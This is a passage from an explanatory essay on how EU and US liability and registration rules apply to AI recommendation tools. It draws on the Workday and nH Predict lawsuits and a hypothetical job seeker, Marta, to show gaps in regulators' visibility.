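The EU's new product liability directive makes claims against developers somewhat easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts have to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so a developer can't rely entirely on a narrow statement of intended use.

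Marta would still face serious obstacles. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and the developer would argue that a list of occupations is just information. She also chose to apply, and an employer chose to hire her. If she lost her benefit instead of injuring her back, the directive wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which would probably protect a university group that publishes its model.

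In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, for discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. The ruling didn't establish that Workday discriminated, but it means a developer can't count on having a case dismissed just because its customers formally make the decisions.

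A deployer's promises can matter as much as the developer's. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, for example, the surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents. If Marta's employment service promised every client "a personal assessment by a counsellor", that promise might be more useful to her in court than anything the developer wrote. Without such a promise, she would have less to base a claim on.

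### Uses that regulators cannot see

All these rules depend on somebody noticing how people use the tool. When the FDA's exemption applies, the software isn't legally a device, so its maker doesn't have to register it or report injuries to the agency. The FDA may hear about a problem only if a doctor or patient complains. Its records wouldn't show it if doctors stopped checking the tool's recommendations.

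Europe will have better records of some tools, because a developer who uses one of the AI Act's four exemptions has to register the system in an EU database, document why the exemption applies and show this documentation to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement. But a developer who decides that a tool isn't on the high-risk list at all doesn't have to register it, so a recommender described as "for conversations only" may never appear in the database.

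The employment service could then start using that recommender for decisions about benefits without changing its code. Legally, the service would become a provider with a long list of duties. The developer might see the same requests as before, and the regulator wouldn't know about the change unless the service registered the tool. Clients whose benefits stop have a right to know that AI was used in the decision, but a service that hasn't recognised its new duties is unlikely to tell them.

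Regulators have even less evidence to examine when clients use tools alone. If Marta asks a general chatbot to suggest a job, or runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no deployer keeps a record that an inspector could request. The chatbot's owner may have stored the conversation, but privacy rules rightly limit who can read it. Closer surveillance of people looking for career advice would probably do more harm than most of the bad suggestions it caught.
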